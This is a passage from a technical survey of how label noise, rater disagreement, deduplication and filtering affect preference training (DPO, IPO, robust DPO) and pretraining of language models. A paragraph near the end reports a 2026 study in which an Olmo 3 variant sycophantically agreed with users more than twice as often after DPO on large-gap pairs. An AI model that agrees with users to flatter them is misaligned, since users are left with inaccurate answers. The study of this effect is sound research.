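| Margin target | γm | γm | The rated margin m measures strength of preference |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization, or IPO, to keep the penalty effective. It replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with a square:

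(Δ − 1/(2β))<sup>2</sup>

Here Δ is the shift towards whichever response the rater preferred, so each vote sets a target shift of 1/(2β) towards the chosen response. The best compromise is the average of these targets, which is a shift towards A of (0.7 − 0.3)/(2β), or 0.2/β, in the ten-rater example and 0.5/β if all ten prefer A. With β at 0.1, the odds of writing A over B rise by a factor of about 7 in the first case and 148 in the second. Deleting the dissenting labels under IPO therefore makes the shift two and a half times as large, but it stays finite.

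The evidence for IPO in that paper comes from tiny examples with three or four possible responses and no language model. In one, the data ranked three responses in a clear order. DPO always chose the top one at every penalty strength, while IPO stayed close to the starting model when the penalty was strong. Kim and colleagues later tried IPO on a chatbot with seven billion parameters. It scored 6.50 on MT-bench, where GPT-4 rates answers out of ten, compared with 7.40 for DPO. One comparison can't establish which method is better, but it does show that a bounded gap doesn't guarantee better answers.

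Label smoothing, which the section on cleaning labels described for classifiers, also works for preference pairs. With a 10 percent error rate, the target for a recorded winner is 0.9 instead of 1, so a unanimous pair gets a gap of ln 9, or 2.20. But smoothing also makes real votes count as less decisive than they were, so the seven-to-three split becomes a target of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

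Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed a loss that removes this bias. If ε is the share of labels that raters reversed by mistake, the loss for a record that prefers A is

[(1 − ε) × loss(A preferred) − ε × loss(B preferred)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random reversals, robust DPO's loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct labels, but it widens the best reward gap. If a tenth of labels are reversed, 70 percent of votes for A implies that 75 percent of people really prefer it, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The best gap then rises from 0.85 to ln 3, or 1.10. For a unanimous pair, the loss falls without limit as the gap grows, so robust DPO doesn't solve the problem that IPO was meant to solve. If a developer sets ε at 0.3, the method treats all three dissenting votes in ten as mistakes and gives the same infinite gap as deleting them.

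Chowdhury and colleagues prove that randomly reversing a fraction ε of the labels multiplies their bound on the model's error by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 when a tenth of labels are wrong and 5 when four-tenths are. The proof assumes that the error rate is known and the same for every pair, but in practice developers would have to choose it by testing several values. Neither this method nor label smoothing distinguishes a pair with an obvious winner from one that people disagree about. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, do treat mislabelling and uncertainty as separate kinds of noise, and analyse training that stops after a limited number of steps.

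Margin targets use extra information about how much better one response is. Kim and colleagues set the target probability to σ(γm), where m is the difference between the two responses' ratings and γ converts rating points into a score gap. When γ is 0.5, a one-point lead gives a target of 62 percent and a four-point lead 88 percent. The target score gap stays finite even if a pair has only one label.

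The researchers tested this on GPT-4's ratings in a dataset called UltraFeedback and on Reddit users' votes on answers. On the Reddit data, ordinary DPO lowered the larger chatbot's MT-bench score from 6.84 to 6.49, while margin targets raised it to 7.23. On the GPT-4 ratings, it scored 7.53 with margin targets and 7.40 with DPO. The same chatbot's average on RewardBench, which tests how well a model picks the better of two responses, also rose from 73.0 to 75.6 percent, although its safety score fell from 73.7 to 71.1.

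The method assumes that a point means the same thing for every prompt. This is doubtful for Reddit votes, because an answer that more people see can collect more votes without being better. Margins are most useful for ties. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) found that the two responses had equal scores in about 17 percent of UltraFeedback pairs. If someone picks a winner arbitrarily in such a pair, DPO pushes the gap wider in that direction without limit, whereas a margin of zero gives a target probability of 50 percent.

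A developer can also get a finite gap by using a separate reward model. Fisch and colleagues train one first, then train the chatbot to match the differences between the reward model's scores. To guard against a bad reward model, they also tried using several and training for the worst case among them. They report results similar to DPO's when the preference data was unbiased and better results when it was biased.

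### Lowering a label's weight instead of deleting it

None of these losses tries to identify which labels are wrong. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, do this without deleting anything. Each record gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and the method models the probability of the recorded label as

w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

where p is the chatbot's estimate that a rater would make the recorded choice. A weight of 1 trusts the label fully, 0.5 ignores it, and 0 reverses it. Training starts with ordinary DPO on all the data. The method then keeps a weight of 1 for every label that the model agrees with or only mildly contradicts, lowers the weights of the others, and trains again.

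Luo and colleagues also work out how much one label can reveal. Suppose we know the true gap d for a pair, and the label is equally likely to be faithful or reversed. Even the best possible test will guess wrong with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>|d|</sup>)

For the seven-to-three pair this is 30 percent, because an honest rater would choose B that often anyway. Finding every reversed label in a dataset of n pairs requires gaps of at least about ln n. For 20,000 pairs this is 9.9, so only about one person in 20,000 would honestly dissent on each pair. Few real comparisons are that clear, so any method working from single labels will miss some errors or flag some honest dissents.

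To test the method, the researchers reversed random labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons and trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter chatbot. The table shows how often a reward model scored this chatbot's answers higher than those of a chatbot trained with ordinary DPO on the unaltered labels, so 50 percent means the two chatbots did equally well.

| Method | No labels reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
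|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability weights | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Reliability weights still worked well with 30 percent of the labels reversed, whereas label smoothing did worse than no correction. But the weighting method flagged only about 30 percent of the reversed labels, along with 11 to 13 percent of the unreversed ones. When a tenth of the labels were reversed, deleting the flagged labels would have removed roughly three good labels for each reversed one. Lowering their weights did less damage, since the flagged labels kept weights above 0.5 and still counted in the direction the rater chose.

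Finding the errors may not be the main reason for the improvement. PLC-DPO, another 2026 method, mixes each label with its reverse according to how the chatbot scores the pair. It did just as well overall, although its corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than they would by chance. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been reversed. The test used random errors and a reward model as the judge, so it provides little evidence about sincere disagreement between people, which the method could also treat as error.

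### Four kinds of repeat

Repeated comparisons raise a different problem, because a repeat can be an accidental copy or a second person's opinion. Preference deduplication affects the four kinds in the table very differently.

| Kind of repeat | Example | Effect of merging |
|---|---|---|
| Copied record | One rater's vote appears in two downloads | Removes votes that nobody cast |
| Independent judgements | Ten people compare A and B | Loses the seven-to-three split |
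| Popular prompt | Hundreds of users ask for a joke | Discards comparisons of different jokes |
| Near-identical responses | Two answers differ by a comma | Pools the votes, but may hide a difference that matters |

**Copied records.** Suppose a faulty script saves one of the three votes for B five times. The data then contains seven votes for each side, and the best gap falls from 0.85 to zero. Merging the copies restores it to 0.85. If the script instead duplicates all ten records, the gap stays at 0.85, but the developer will overestimate how certain that figure is, and the pair will have twice as much influence on the reward model as it should.

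Copies can easily enter a collection that combines several public datasets, because some public datasets are versions of each other. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), a study of how training targets affect reward models, uses both UltraFeedback and a reformatted version of it, and treats the two as a single source in some of its checks.

When repeated comparisons are independent judgements, the number of repeats shows how strong the preference is, so merging them destroys information. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 sources. The paper's deduplication rule discards any record whose conversation, preferred response and rejected response all match those of another. This is a sensible way to remove copies, but it ignores who made each judgement. It would turn both a seven-to-three split and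 a nine-to-one split into a tie, while a unanimous pair would keep a single vote. One dissent would then change the best-fitting gap between the two responses' rewards from infinity to zero. How much this matters for the collection depends on how many of its sources had several people judge the same pair.

Developers can avoid mistaking separate votes for duplicates by storing a rater identifier and a time with each vote, and merging only records that match on those too. They can then combine the remaining votes on each pair into one row with a count for each side, which gives the same loss as keeping the records separate. If one person judges a pair twice on different days, the second vote shows how consistent that person is, though it isn't independent of the first.

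**Popular prompts.** A prompt's popularity shows what people ask for, not how strongly they prefer one answer over another. If hundreds of users ask for a joke and compare different pairs of jokes, keeping only one comparison would throw away most of what the data shows about humour. The developer can reduce the prompt's influence without deleting anything by dividing each comparison's loss by n<sub>x</sub>, the number of comparisons for that prompt:

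total loss = Σ<sub>x</sub> (1/n<sub>x</sub>) × Σ<sub>i</sub> loss<sub>i</sub>(x)

In the ten-rater example, the weights become 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, so the best gap is still 0.85. But a prompt with one careless vote now counts as much as a prompt with ten careful ones. Leaving popular prompts at full weight makes sense if the reward model should do well on average for users who ask similar things, while equal weights give rare requests more influence.

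Merging prompts is easier to justify when building a test. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, groups prompts with similar meanings and keeps one from each group, so that common requests don't dominate the score. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* keeps repeated prompts in its final test but removes any that also appear in its other data, which reduced the test from 24,806 pairs to 22,561. These pairs cover 12,554 prompts, and the analysis groups them by prompt because results for the same prompt aren't independent.

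Suppose five people compare response A with response B and split four to one, and another five compare B with a copy of A that has one extra comma and split three to two. Pooling the votes gives a better estimate than either group alone. Comparing the two versions of A with each other would be less useful, because any preference would be close to arbitrary. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used a separate reward model to check several preference datasets, and it suggests that near-identical responses may weaken the signal in HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2.

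Comparisons between identical texts can be rare even when duplicates are common. In a study of search results, *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (2022), 460 of 1,570 passages had an exact duplicate among the candidates for the same question, but only 1.7 percent of 9,713 judgements compared identical texts. The duplicates also provided a check on the ranking. For eight questions, the top passage had exactly one duplicate, and in six of them the duplicate also reached the top five.

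Two responses can look alike but differ in an important way, as when one gives a dose of 5 milligrams and the other gives 50. RM-Bench, one of the tests Liu and colleagues used, includes nearly identical responses in which a change of a word or so introduces a factual error. A program that merges responses by overall similarity could delete the comparisons that teach a reward model to notice such errors.

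There seems to be little controlled evidence on how much preference deduplication changes a trained model. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) tested a different question, whether overlap between its training data and RewardBench had inflated its score on that benchmark. The training data contained 42 prompts that shared at least seven consecutive words with RewardBench prompts, and retraining without the overlap changed the score from 93.7 to 93.3. Removing the overlap would have left repeated judgements within the training data untouched.

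## Experiments on filtering preference data

Researchers know more about deleting preference pairs that look mislabelled than about merging duplicates. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods in the PrefCleanBench benchmark. Yeh and Li applied each method to four preference datasets and compared chatbots trained on the cleaned data with chatbots trained on the uncleaned data.

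### Thirteen ways to clean preference data

Most of the methods use other models to check whether the recorded choice looks right. The simplest has GPT-4o score both responses and flags the pair if the rejected response scores higher. Another trains eight reward models on the dataset itself and flags the pairs in which the preferred response outscores the rejected one by the least, or scores lower. The committee methods use six public reward models, each of which votes against a pair if it scores the rejected response higher. One version flags only the pairs that all six vote against, and another flags those that more than half vote against. For each method, Yeh and Li tried both deleting the flagged pairs and flipping their labels.

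The remaining methods don't use a judge. Two of them tag the prompts by topic and keep about 6,000, either those with the most tags or a varied selection. The others measure how much a prompt helps a language model predict the response.

The main experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. The researchers first trained it to imitate the preferred responses and then applied DPO. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the finished chatbot's answers. The table gives the average score for some of the methods.

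| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Delete if most of the six models object | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip if most of the six models object | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Delete if all six models object | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Delete if GPT-4o objects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Keep the 6,000 prompts with the most tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

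Deleting pairs by majority vote was the only method that raised the score on all four datasets. Cleaning lowered the score in 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. Deletion scored higher than flipping in 16 of the 20 cases where the researchers tried both.

To see why flipping did worse, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. The chatbots gave these generic or made-up answers, so neither response deserved to win. The vote was therefore partly filtering out bad prompts. Some of the flagged labels were correct, so flipping them added errors.

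The committee's results on PKU-SafeRLHF are hard to explain. Deleting only the pairs that all six models rejected cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, while deleting every pair that a majority rejected raised it to 8.48. The larger deletion includes everything in the smaller one, so if both rules mainly removed bad labels, the smaller deletion should have brought part of the benefit. The results table has no error bars, so differences between training runs may account for some of the discrepancy.

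Yeh and Li also suggest why the majority vote did better than GPT-4o alone. When both responses are harmful, a single judge still has to pick one, so it keeps about half of these pairs by chance. They argue that a committee will split on such pairs and is more likely to remove them. But the committee removes a pair only if at least four of the six models vote against it. If each model voted at random, that would happen only 34 percent of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than GPT-4o does. The explanation works only if the six models tend to vote against the same harmful pairs.

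The best amount to delete is also unclear. For the method based on reward gaps, the researchers tried deleting 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the pairs and concluded that 20 to 30 percent works best. On Anthropic-HH, the scores were 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06, which show no steady trend. On UltraFeedback, every amount lowered the score, and larger deletions lowered it more. The main comparison uses the best-performing share for each dataset, which gives an advantage to the methods that have this setting.

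### How much of the gain came from better labels

Yeh and Li repeated the test with seven training methods besides DPO, and majority deletion raised the score in 30 of the 32 combinations of training method and dataset. The methods included IPO and robust DPO, whose losses limit the effect of overconfident or wrong labels. Robust DPO tolerates random label errors but can't do much about a prompt that has no good answer, and deletion raised its Anthropic-HH score from 4.24 to 5.39.

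Results were less consistent when the researchers trained four other language models. Deletion raised the score in all eight tests on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of the eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. This may be because the last two datasets had fewer labels worth removing. GPT-4 had rated all the responses in UltraFeedback, and Nvidia had already dropped comparisons with high disagreement from HelpSteer2.

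Some of the gain may be unrelated to the labels. Keeping only the 6,000 prompts with the most tags discards about 96 percent of Anthropic-HH without using the labels, yet it produced more than half the improvement of majority deletion. Filtering also shortens training. At the paper's batch size, 6,000 pairs give about 94 updates in the DPO stage, compared with about 2,500 for the full dataset. Deleting a pair also removes its preferred response from the earlier imitation stage, so the chatbot may have improved because it copied fewer bad answers. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs the vote removed or include a random deletion of the same size, so we can't separate these effects.

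The experiments also used models to evaluate the results. If reward models share a bias toward, say, long answers, then deleting the pairs that contradict that bias will raise another reward model's scores whether or not people like the result. Yeh and Li checked the scores with two further reward models, which mostly agreed, although one rated majority deletion slightly below no cleaning on UltraFeedback. They also found close agreement between human and GPT-4o verdicts on 50 Anthropic-HH examples. This is some reassurance, but the comparison covered only one cleaning method on one dataset.

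The paper's other measure, the win-tie rate, makes cleaning look better than it was. GPT-4o compares the two chatbots' answers, and the rate is the share of prompts on which the cleaned chatbot wins or ties. If two equally good chatbots tie on 30 percent of prompts, each wins 35 percent and has a win-tie rate of 65 percent. A rate slightly above 50 percent can therefore mean that the cleaned chatbot lost more often than it won. The rate was above 50 percent in 45 of the 52 combinations, including the one where unanimous deletion cut the PKU-SafeRLHF score to 3.27.

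The experiment is good evidence that deleting pairs by majority vote can improve a chatbot's average answer, as judged by models. Yeh and Li acknowledge that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. An average score wouldn't show whether this happened.

### Deleting users who click at random

Filtering should work best when the bad labels are random. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, tested this for chatbot users who see two responses and click the one they prefer. Users know what they meant by their questions, but nobody pays them to choose carefully, and developers can't easily add test questions because users write the prompts.

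The method shows users responses from two different models, A and B, where A is usually better. Careful users should pick A more often than careless ones do:

P(user j picks A) = 1/2 + η<sub>j</sub> × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often attentive users prefer A, and η<sub>j</sub> is user j's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always pays attention. An algorithm estimates the spread of attentiveness across all users, then uses each user's clicks to estimate that user's attentiveness. It doesn't need the text of the prompts or responses.

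Cai and Li simulated 400 users who each judged 50 pairs. When a user was paying attention, a reward model made the choice, and otherwise the choice was a coin flip. In one version, a fifth of the users were attentive only 20 percent of the time and the rest 98 percent of the time, so about 9 percent of all labels were wrong. The researchers kept the 80 percent of users who seemed most attentive and trained a chatbot with DPO. Filtering raised its win rate against the untrained chatbot from 63 to 67 percent with prompts from UltraFeedback, and from 67 to 73 percent with prompts from HelpSteer3.

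The method depends on the two models differing in quality. The next table shows results for different pairs of models and a wider spread of attentiveness. The expected clicks are calculated from the formula, and the win rates were measured in the experiment.

| | Strong and weak model | Two closer models | Same model twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often attentive users prefer A (μ) | 98% | 74% | 50% |
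| Clicks on A in 50, always attentive | 49 | 37 | 25 |
| Clicks on A in 50, attentive half the time | 37 | 31 | 25 |
| Win rate without filtering | 58% | 60% | 59% |
| Win rate with filtering | 64% | 64% | 59% |
| Win rate if true attentiveness were known | 67% | 67% | 67% |

When both responses come from the same model, careful and careless users choose response A equally often, so the filter cannot distinguish the two groups. When most simulated users were careful, keeping 80 percent of them all worked best, but keeping fewer worked better when more were careless.

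The simulation suits the method because every attentive user follows the same reward model. Suppose a real user sincerely prefers model B's shorter answers and picks them in 40 of 50 comparisons. The formula doesn't account for a consistent preference for B, so it would give this user an attentiveness of about zero, and the filter would delete all 50 labels. The dissenter in the ten-comment example had the same problem. The experiment therefore supports deleting random clicks, but it can't measure how many sincere users would also lose their labels.

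### When raters disagree about toxicity

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Each participant rated five responses on five-point scales for toxicity and four other qualities. The researchers then trained seven language models with DPO on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement among raters in five ways.

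The table shows how much each approach reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer's toxicity from 0 to 1. The paper and its supplement don't give the size of each training set, so the sizes in the last column are estimates based on the number of ratings and the rate of disagreement.

| Handling of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity | Labels available |
|---|---|---|
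| Keep all ratings | 0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 | 1,761 |
| Take the majority rating | 0.158 | 1,761 |
| Pick one rating at random | 0.146 | 1,761 |
| Keep only items with full consensus | 0.039 | About 260 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping all ratings reduced toxicity by 53 percent more than majority voting did, but it also supplied about three times as many labels. The poor result for full consensus is even harder to interpret. Raters differed on about 85 percent of items, if "agree" and "strongly agree" count as different ratings, so requiring consensus leaves only about 15 percent of the items. A model trained on so little data might do badly even if the deleted ratings had contained nothing useful.

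Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both give one label per item. Averaging reduced toxicity by 45 percent more than majority voting did, because it keeps some of the strength of each opinion. If one rater strongly disagrees that a response is toxic (1) and two agree (4 and 4), the majority rating is "agree" (4), while the average is "neutral" (3).

Majority voting also works badly with so few raters on a five-point scale. Each item had about three ratings on average, and some had only two. When two raters differed, or three all gave different answers, there was no majority, and the researchers broke the tie at random. This may explain why majority voting did only slightly better than picking one rating at random. Its disadvantage would probably be smaller with more raters or fewer options.

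The researchers conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. Their results are better evidence for keeping the strength of opinions than for keeping disagreement itself, because averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, and averaging hides disagreement too. For example, a 1 and a 5 average to 3, just as two 3s do. A separate experiment on rating scales also supports keeping the strength of opinions. When the researchers kept all ratings but merged the five points into three, toxicity fell by 0.225 instead of 0.242. With a yes-or-no scale that dropped neutral ratings, it fell by 0.198.

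Men in the study tended to rate the same responses as less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic answers (by 0.035 points) than models trained on men's. A filter that removed more women's ratings than men's could therefore change a model's behaviour even if every remaining rating were sincere.

Lower toxicity is a narrow measure of success. A chatbot could achieve it by giving bland answers, and the test doesn't show whether the models handled contested questions better. In a check of only 50 responses, GPT-4o-mini's scores matched the judgements of two human experts about 85 percent of the time.

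### Reward models that can't tell when people disagree

A reward model trained on every rater's label may still not learn which comparisons divide people. Zhang and colleagues, whose analysis of why raters disagree appears earlier, trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They used either the majority label for each pair or every rater's label, and tested the models on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

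The reward models favoured one response about as strongly when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed. Training on every label made the models less confident in general. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, the average predicted chance that someone would prefer the favoured response fell from 79 to 67 percent. But the gap between the two responses' scores still couldn't be used to identify contested pairs. The researchers calculated the chance that a model would rank a strongly contested pair as more contested than another pair. For models trained on every label, it was 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

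This seems to conflict with the ten-rater example, where keeping all the votes produced a moderate gap of 0.85, but that calculation covers only one pair. A reward model has to predict the gap for new pairs from the text alone. With roughly 10,000 pairs and three to five raters for each, these models apparently didn't learn what makes people disagree.

Zhang and colleagues did better with a reward model that predicts two numbers for each response, an average score and how much people's scores vary. A rater slightly prefers a response that scores more than 0.5 points higher than the other, and significantly prefers one that scores more than 1.5 points higher. Suppose response A leads response B by one point on average. If the standard deviation of that lead across people is 0.5, almost nobody prefers B. If it is 2, about 23 percent of people prefer B, including the 11 percent of people who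 prefer it significantly. An ordinary reward model could assign the same gap in both cases.

This model scored 0.62 at finding contested pairs on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted which response people preferred about as accurately as an ordinary reward model. Another version, which predicts the full spread of ratings, scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2 but was slightly less accurate at predicting preferences. These scores are better than chance but too low to identify contested pairs reliably. Still, a developer who had kept only majority labels couldn't have trained either model.

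### Why the experiments reach different results

The experiments started with different kinds of conflict in the data.

| Experiment | Main source of conflict | What remained after filtering | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and Li | Poor prompts, wrong labels and probably differences in taste | Not reported for the majority vote | Reward models and GPT-4o |
| Cai and Li | Simulated random clicks | 80% of users | Mainly a reward model |
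| Ali and colleagues | Differences of opinion | About 15% of items under full consensus | GPT-4o-mini |

Ali and colleagues first removed about a quarter of the people they recruited, for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes, or giving the same answer to every question. "Keep all ratings" therefore meant keeping all ratings from people who seemed to be paying attention, so the findings aren't evidence against removing careless raters. They are consistent with the simulation, where the filter targeted people who weren't paying attention.

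The amount of data left after filtering matters too. Anthropic-HH has 160,800 training pairs, so a developer can delete a large share and still have plenty to train on. A study with 1,761 items would have too few left after deleting 85 percent of them. A filtering rule that worked on a large dataset is therefore risky to use on a small one, even if the labels are equally noisy.

None of these training experiments tested how well the chatbots handled questions that divide people, and automated judges are poorly suited to testing it. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model acting as judge picked a winner in 74 percent of MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed and 73 percent of pairs on which they agreed. When raters disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse, the judge preferred the response that complied in 68 percent of cases and the refusal in 18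 percent. If keeping disagreement in the training data made a chatbot more cautious, or more likely to ask what the user meant, such a judge could give it a lower score.

Zhang and colleagues recommend removing contested prompts from general tests that use language models as judges. They used their reward model to rank the prompts in one such test, WildBench, by how divisive they seemed, and read the top 50. In 21 of these, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. Dropping these prompts makes the test fairer to chatbots that follow a consistent policy. But a developer would then need another test for contested requests, because users will still make them.

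### What developers remove in practice

It is hard to know how much commercial developers filter their preference data. Xu and colleagues note that the major public preference datasets have either one rater per comparison or a single consensus label. They also cite an analysis showing that, after 2022, the developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting who their raters were or how they trained them. Most published examples of filtering come from open models and research projects.

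Developers commonly drop comparisons that are close to a tie. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta filtered out pairs with similar responses before training its reward model. When Llama 3 used tools such as a search engine, Meta also let raters edit one of its two responses if both had major problems. This gave Meta a good response to train on.

More recent projects have similar rules. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which describes models that transcribe text from images, scored each response out of 1,000. The developers discarded pairs in which both responses scored below 800. If the better response scored at least 900, they kept the pair only when the gap was at least 200 points. They reason that when two responses are nearly equal, DPO pushes the model in almost the same direction for both, which interferes with learning.

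Near-ties are also harder for people to judge consistently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants repeat some of their comparisons three days later. They chose the same response in 68 percent of 75 repeats. Slight preferences were the least consistent, so the study tested reward models only on pairs where someone had called one response "much better". It had already dropped 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other unusual behaviour.

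A filter that removes near-ties can also remove pairs on which raters strongly disagree, if it uses their average rating. Suppose four raters compare two responses on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means the responses are equally good, and give −3, −3, 3 and 3. The average is 0, the same as if all four had rated the responses equally good, so the filter would remove the pair even though every rater had a strong preference. Also checking the spread of the ratings would distinguish the two cases.

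*Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for text, images and other media, dropped 15 percent of its samples because raters couldn't agree on a preferred output. It had already removed 23 percent because the criteria for judging were too vague or too specific. Dropping contested samples is easier to defend here than for general chatbot data, because raters had to apply a written criterion to each comparison instead of choosing whichever response they liked. If they couldn't agree, the criterion may not have settled the question.

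Some developers now avoid the problem by creating pairs with an obvious winner. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, argues that the difference in quality between the two responses matters most in preference data. In one of its datasets, the preferred response comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, so no rater has to choose. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another open model trained on the same data. At first DPO made the model less accurate, but its developers traced this to a feature of the model's design and got better results after switching it off.

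Training on pairs with a clear winner can still have side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined a version of Olmo 3 whose DPO data included 125,000 of these large-gap pairs and 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model. After DPO, the model sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often as before, and the rate stayed high through the next stage of training. Training on the large-gap pairs alone increased this behaviour more than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone, possibly because a large model and a small one differ in many ways besides quality, and DPO can strengthen any of those differences.

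## Contradictory and toxic text in pretraining

During pretraining, which comes before any preference training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. The model picks up most of its knowledge at this stage. Web text has no raters, so its noise takes other forms, such as pages that contradict themselves, repeat each other or contain abuse. Developers usually clean the text before training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists duplicate and near-duplicate passages, "not safe for work" content and personal information among the things its developers filtered.

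### Teaching a model when to trust the prompt

A language model can answer a question from memory or from text in the prompt, such as a document from a search engine. When the two conflict, the model should follow the document if the facts have changed since training, but not if the document gets a well-known date wrong. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) investigated which features of the training text teach a model to handle these conflicts.

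The researchers trained small models from scratch on invented biographies of 50,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and subject of study. They then tested the models in three ways. The first test was to recall details about people from the training data. The second was to find a new person's details in a prompt containing one paragraph about that person and paragraphs about two others. In the third, the prompt gave false details about someone from the training data, and the researchers recorded whether the model's answer matched the training data or the prompt.

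When each document described a person only once, the models learned to recall facts but not to use information in the prompt. The researchers then wrote documents with two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order. Models trained on these documents learned to do both, but when the prompt contradicted a fact from training, they consistently followed the prompt, even if they could recall the fact almost perfectly.

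Next, the researchers added contradictions by replacing details in a document's opening paragraph with random ones, at a rate of 1, 5 or 10 percent, while leaving the later paragraph correct. Even at 1 percent, the models came to rely on memorized details over the prompt as training went on. But they also became worse at using the prompt, including for new people, about whom they had memorized nothing.

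Making some people much more common than others largely fixed this. In the skewed version, a person's frequency was proportional to 1/r, where r is their rank, so the most common person appeared ten times as often as the tenth. The table shows how often the models, at the end of training, correctly read a new person's details from the prompt.

| Details changed | Everyone equally common | Skewed frequencies |
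|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

Models trained on data with skewed frequencies and 1 percent errors answered from memory about the most common people and from the prompt about the rarest. Skew without errors didn't produce this behaviour. When the prompt contradicted what a model had learned about a common person, the model gave the learned answer 19.5 percent of the time if its training data had no errors and 97 percent of the time if the data had 1 percent errors.

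### Why a few contradictions help

Training rewards any method that predicts the next token. Suppose many documents each state a person's birthday twice. If the two dates always match, the model can predict the second by copying the first, and training gives it no incentive to use what it has memorized about the person. A model that never sees contradictions therefore can't learn when the text in its context is unreliable.

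Now suppose 1 percent of first statements are wrong, so copying gives the right date 99 percent of the time. If the model can recall a famous person's birthday 99.7 percent of the time, memory is slightly more accurate than copying. If it can recall an obscure person's birthday only 20 percent of the time, copying is far more accurate. To predict well, the model has to learn how reliable its memory is for each person.

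This also explains why the skew matters. When everyone is equally common, the model eventually memorises everyone and hardly needs to copy from the prompt. A skewed distribution includes rare people, for whom copying remains useful. Kim and colleagues found some support for this by tracking which earlier tokens the model attended to when it answered questions about new people. During training with equal frequencies and 1 percent errors, its attention moved from the answer in the prompt to the person's name, as would be expected if it were relying on memorised facts, even though it had none about these people.

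The right amounts probably depend on the model. With a much steeper skew, the models never learned to recall facts reliably, because most people appeared too rarely. The same happened when the researchers kept the frequencies equal but doubled the number of people to 100,000, apparently more than such a small model could memorise.

The errors in these experiments were random, so a person's true details still appeared far more often than any false detail. A model would learn a false claim that many websites repeat, just as it learns consistent labelling errors, so the results support tolerating scattered mistakes but not keeping widespread misinformation.

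### The check against real pretraining

Researchers can't easily vary one feature of a real web collection and retrain a large model each time, so Kim and colleagues instead examined Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout pretraining. They asked each copy for the capitals of countries, sometimes after a prompt that gave a false capital.

The order of events matched the small experiments. The models learned to use the prompt before they could recall capitals. At first they gave the prompt's answer when it conflicted with memory, but later they shifted towards memory. By the end, the 6.9-billion-parameter version gave the remembered capital 87 percent of the time and the false one 5 percent. A second model, Olmo-7B, followed a similar course and ended at 55 and 39 percent. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with biographies, because models might rely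 more on memory simply because their recall improves, whatever contradictions the text contains.

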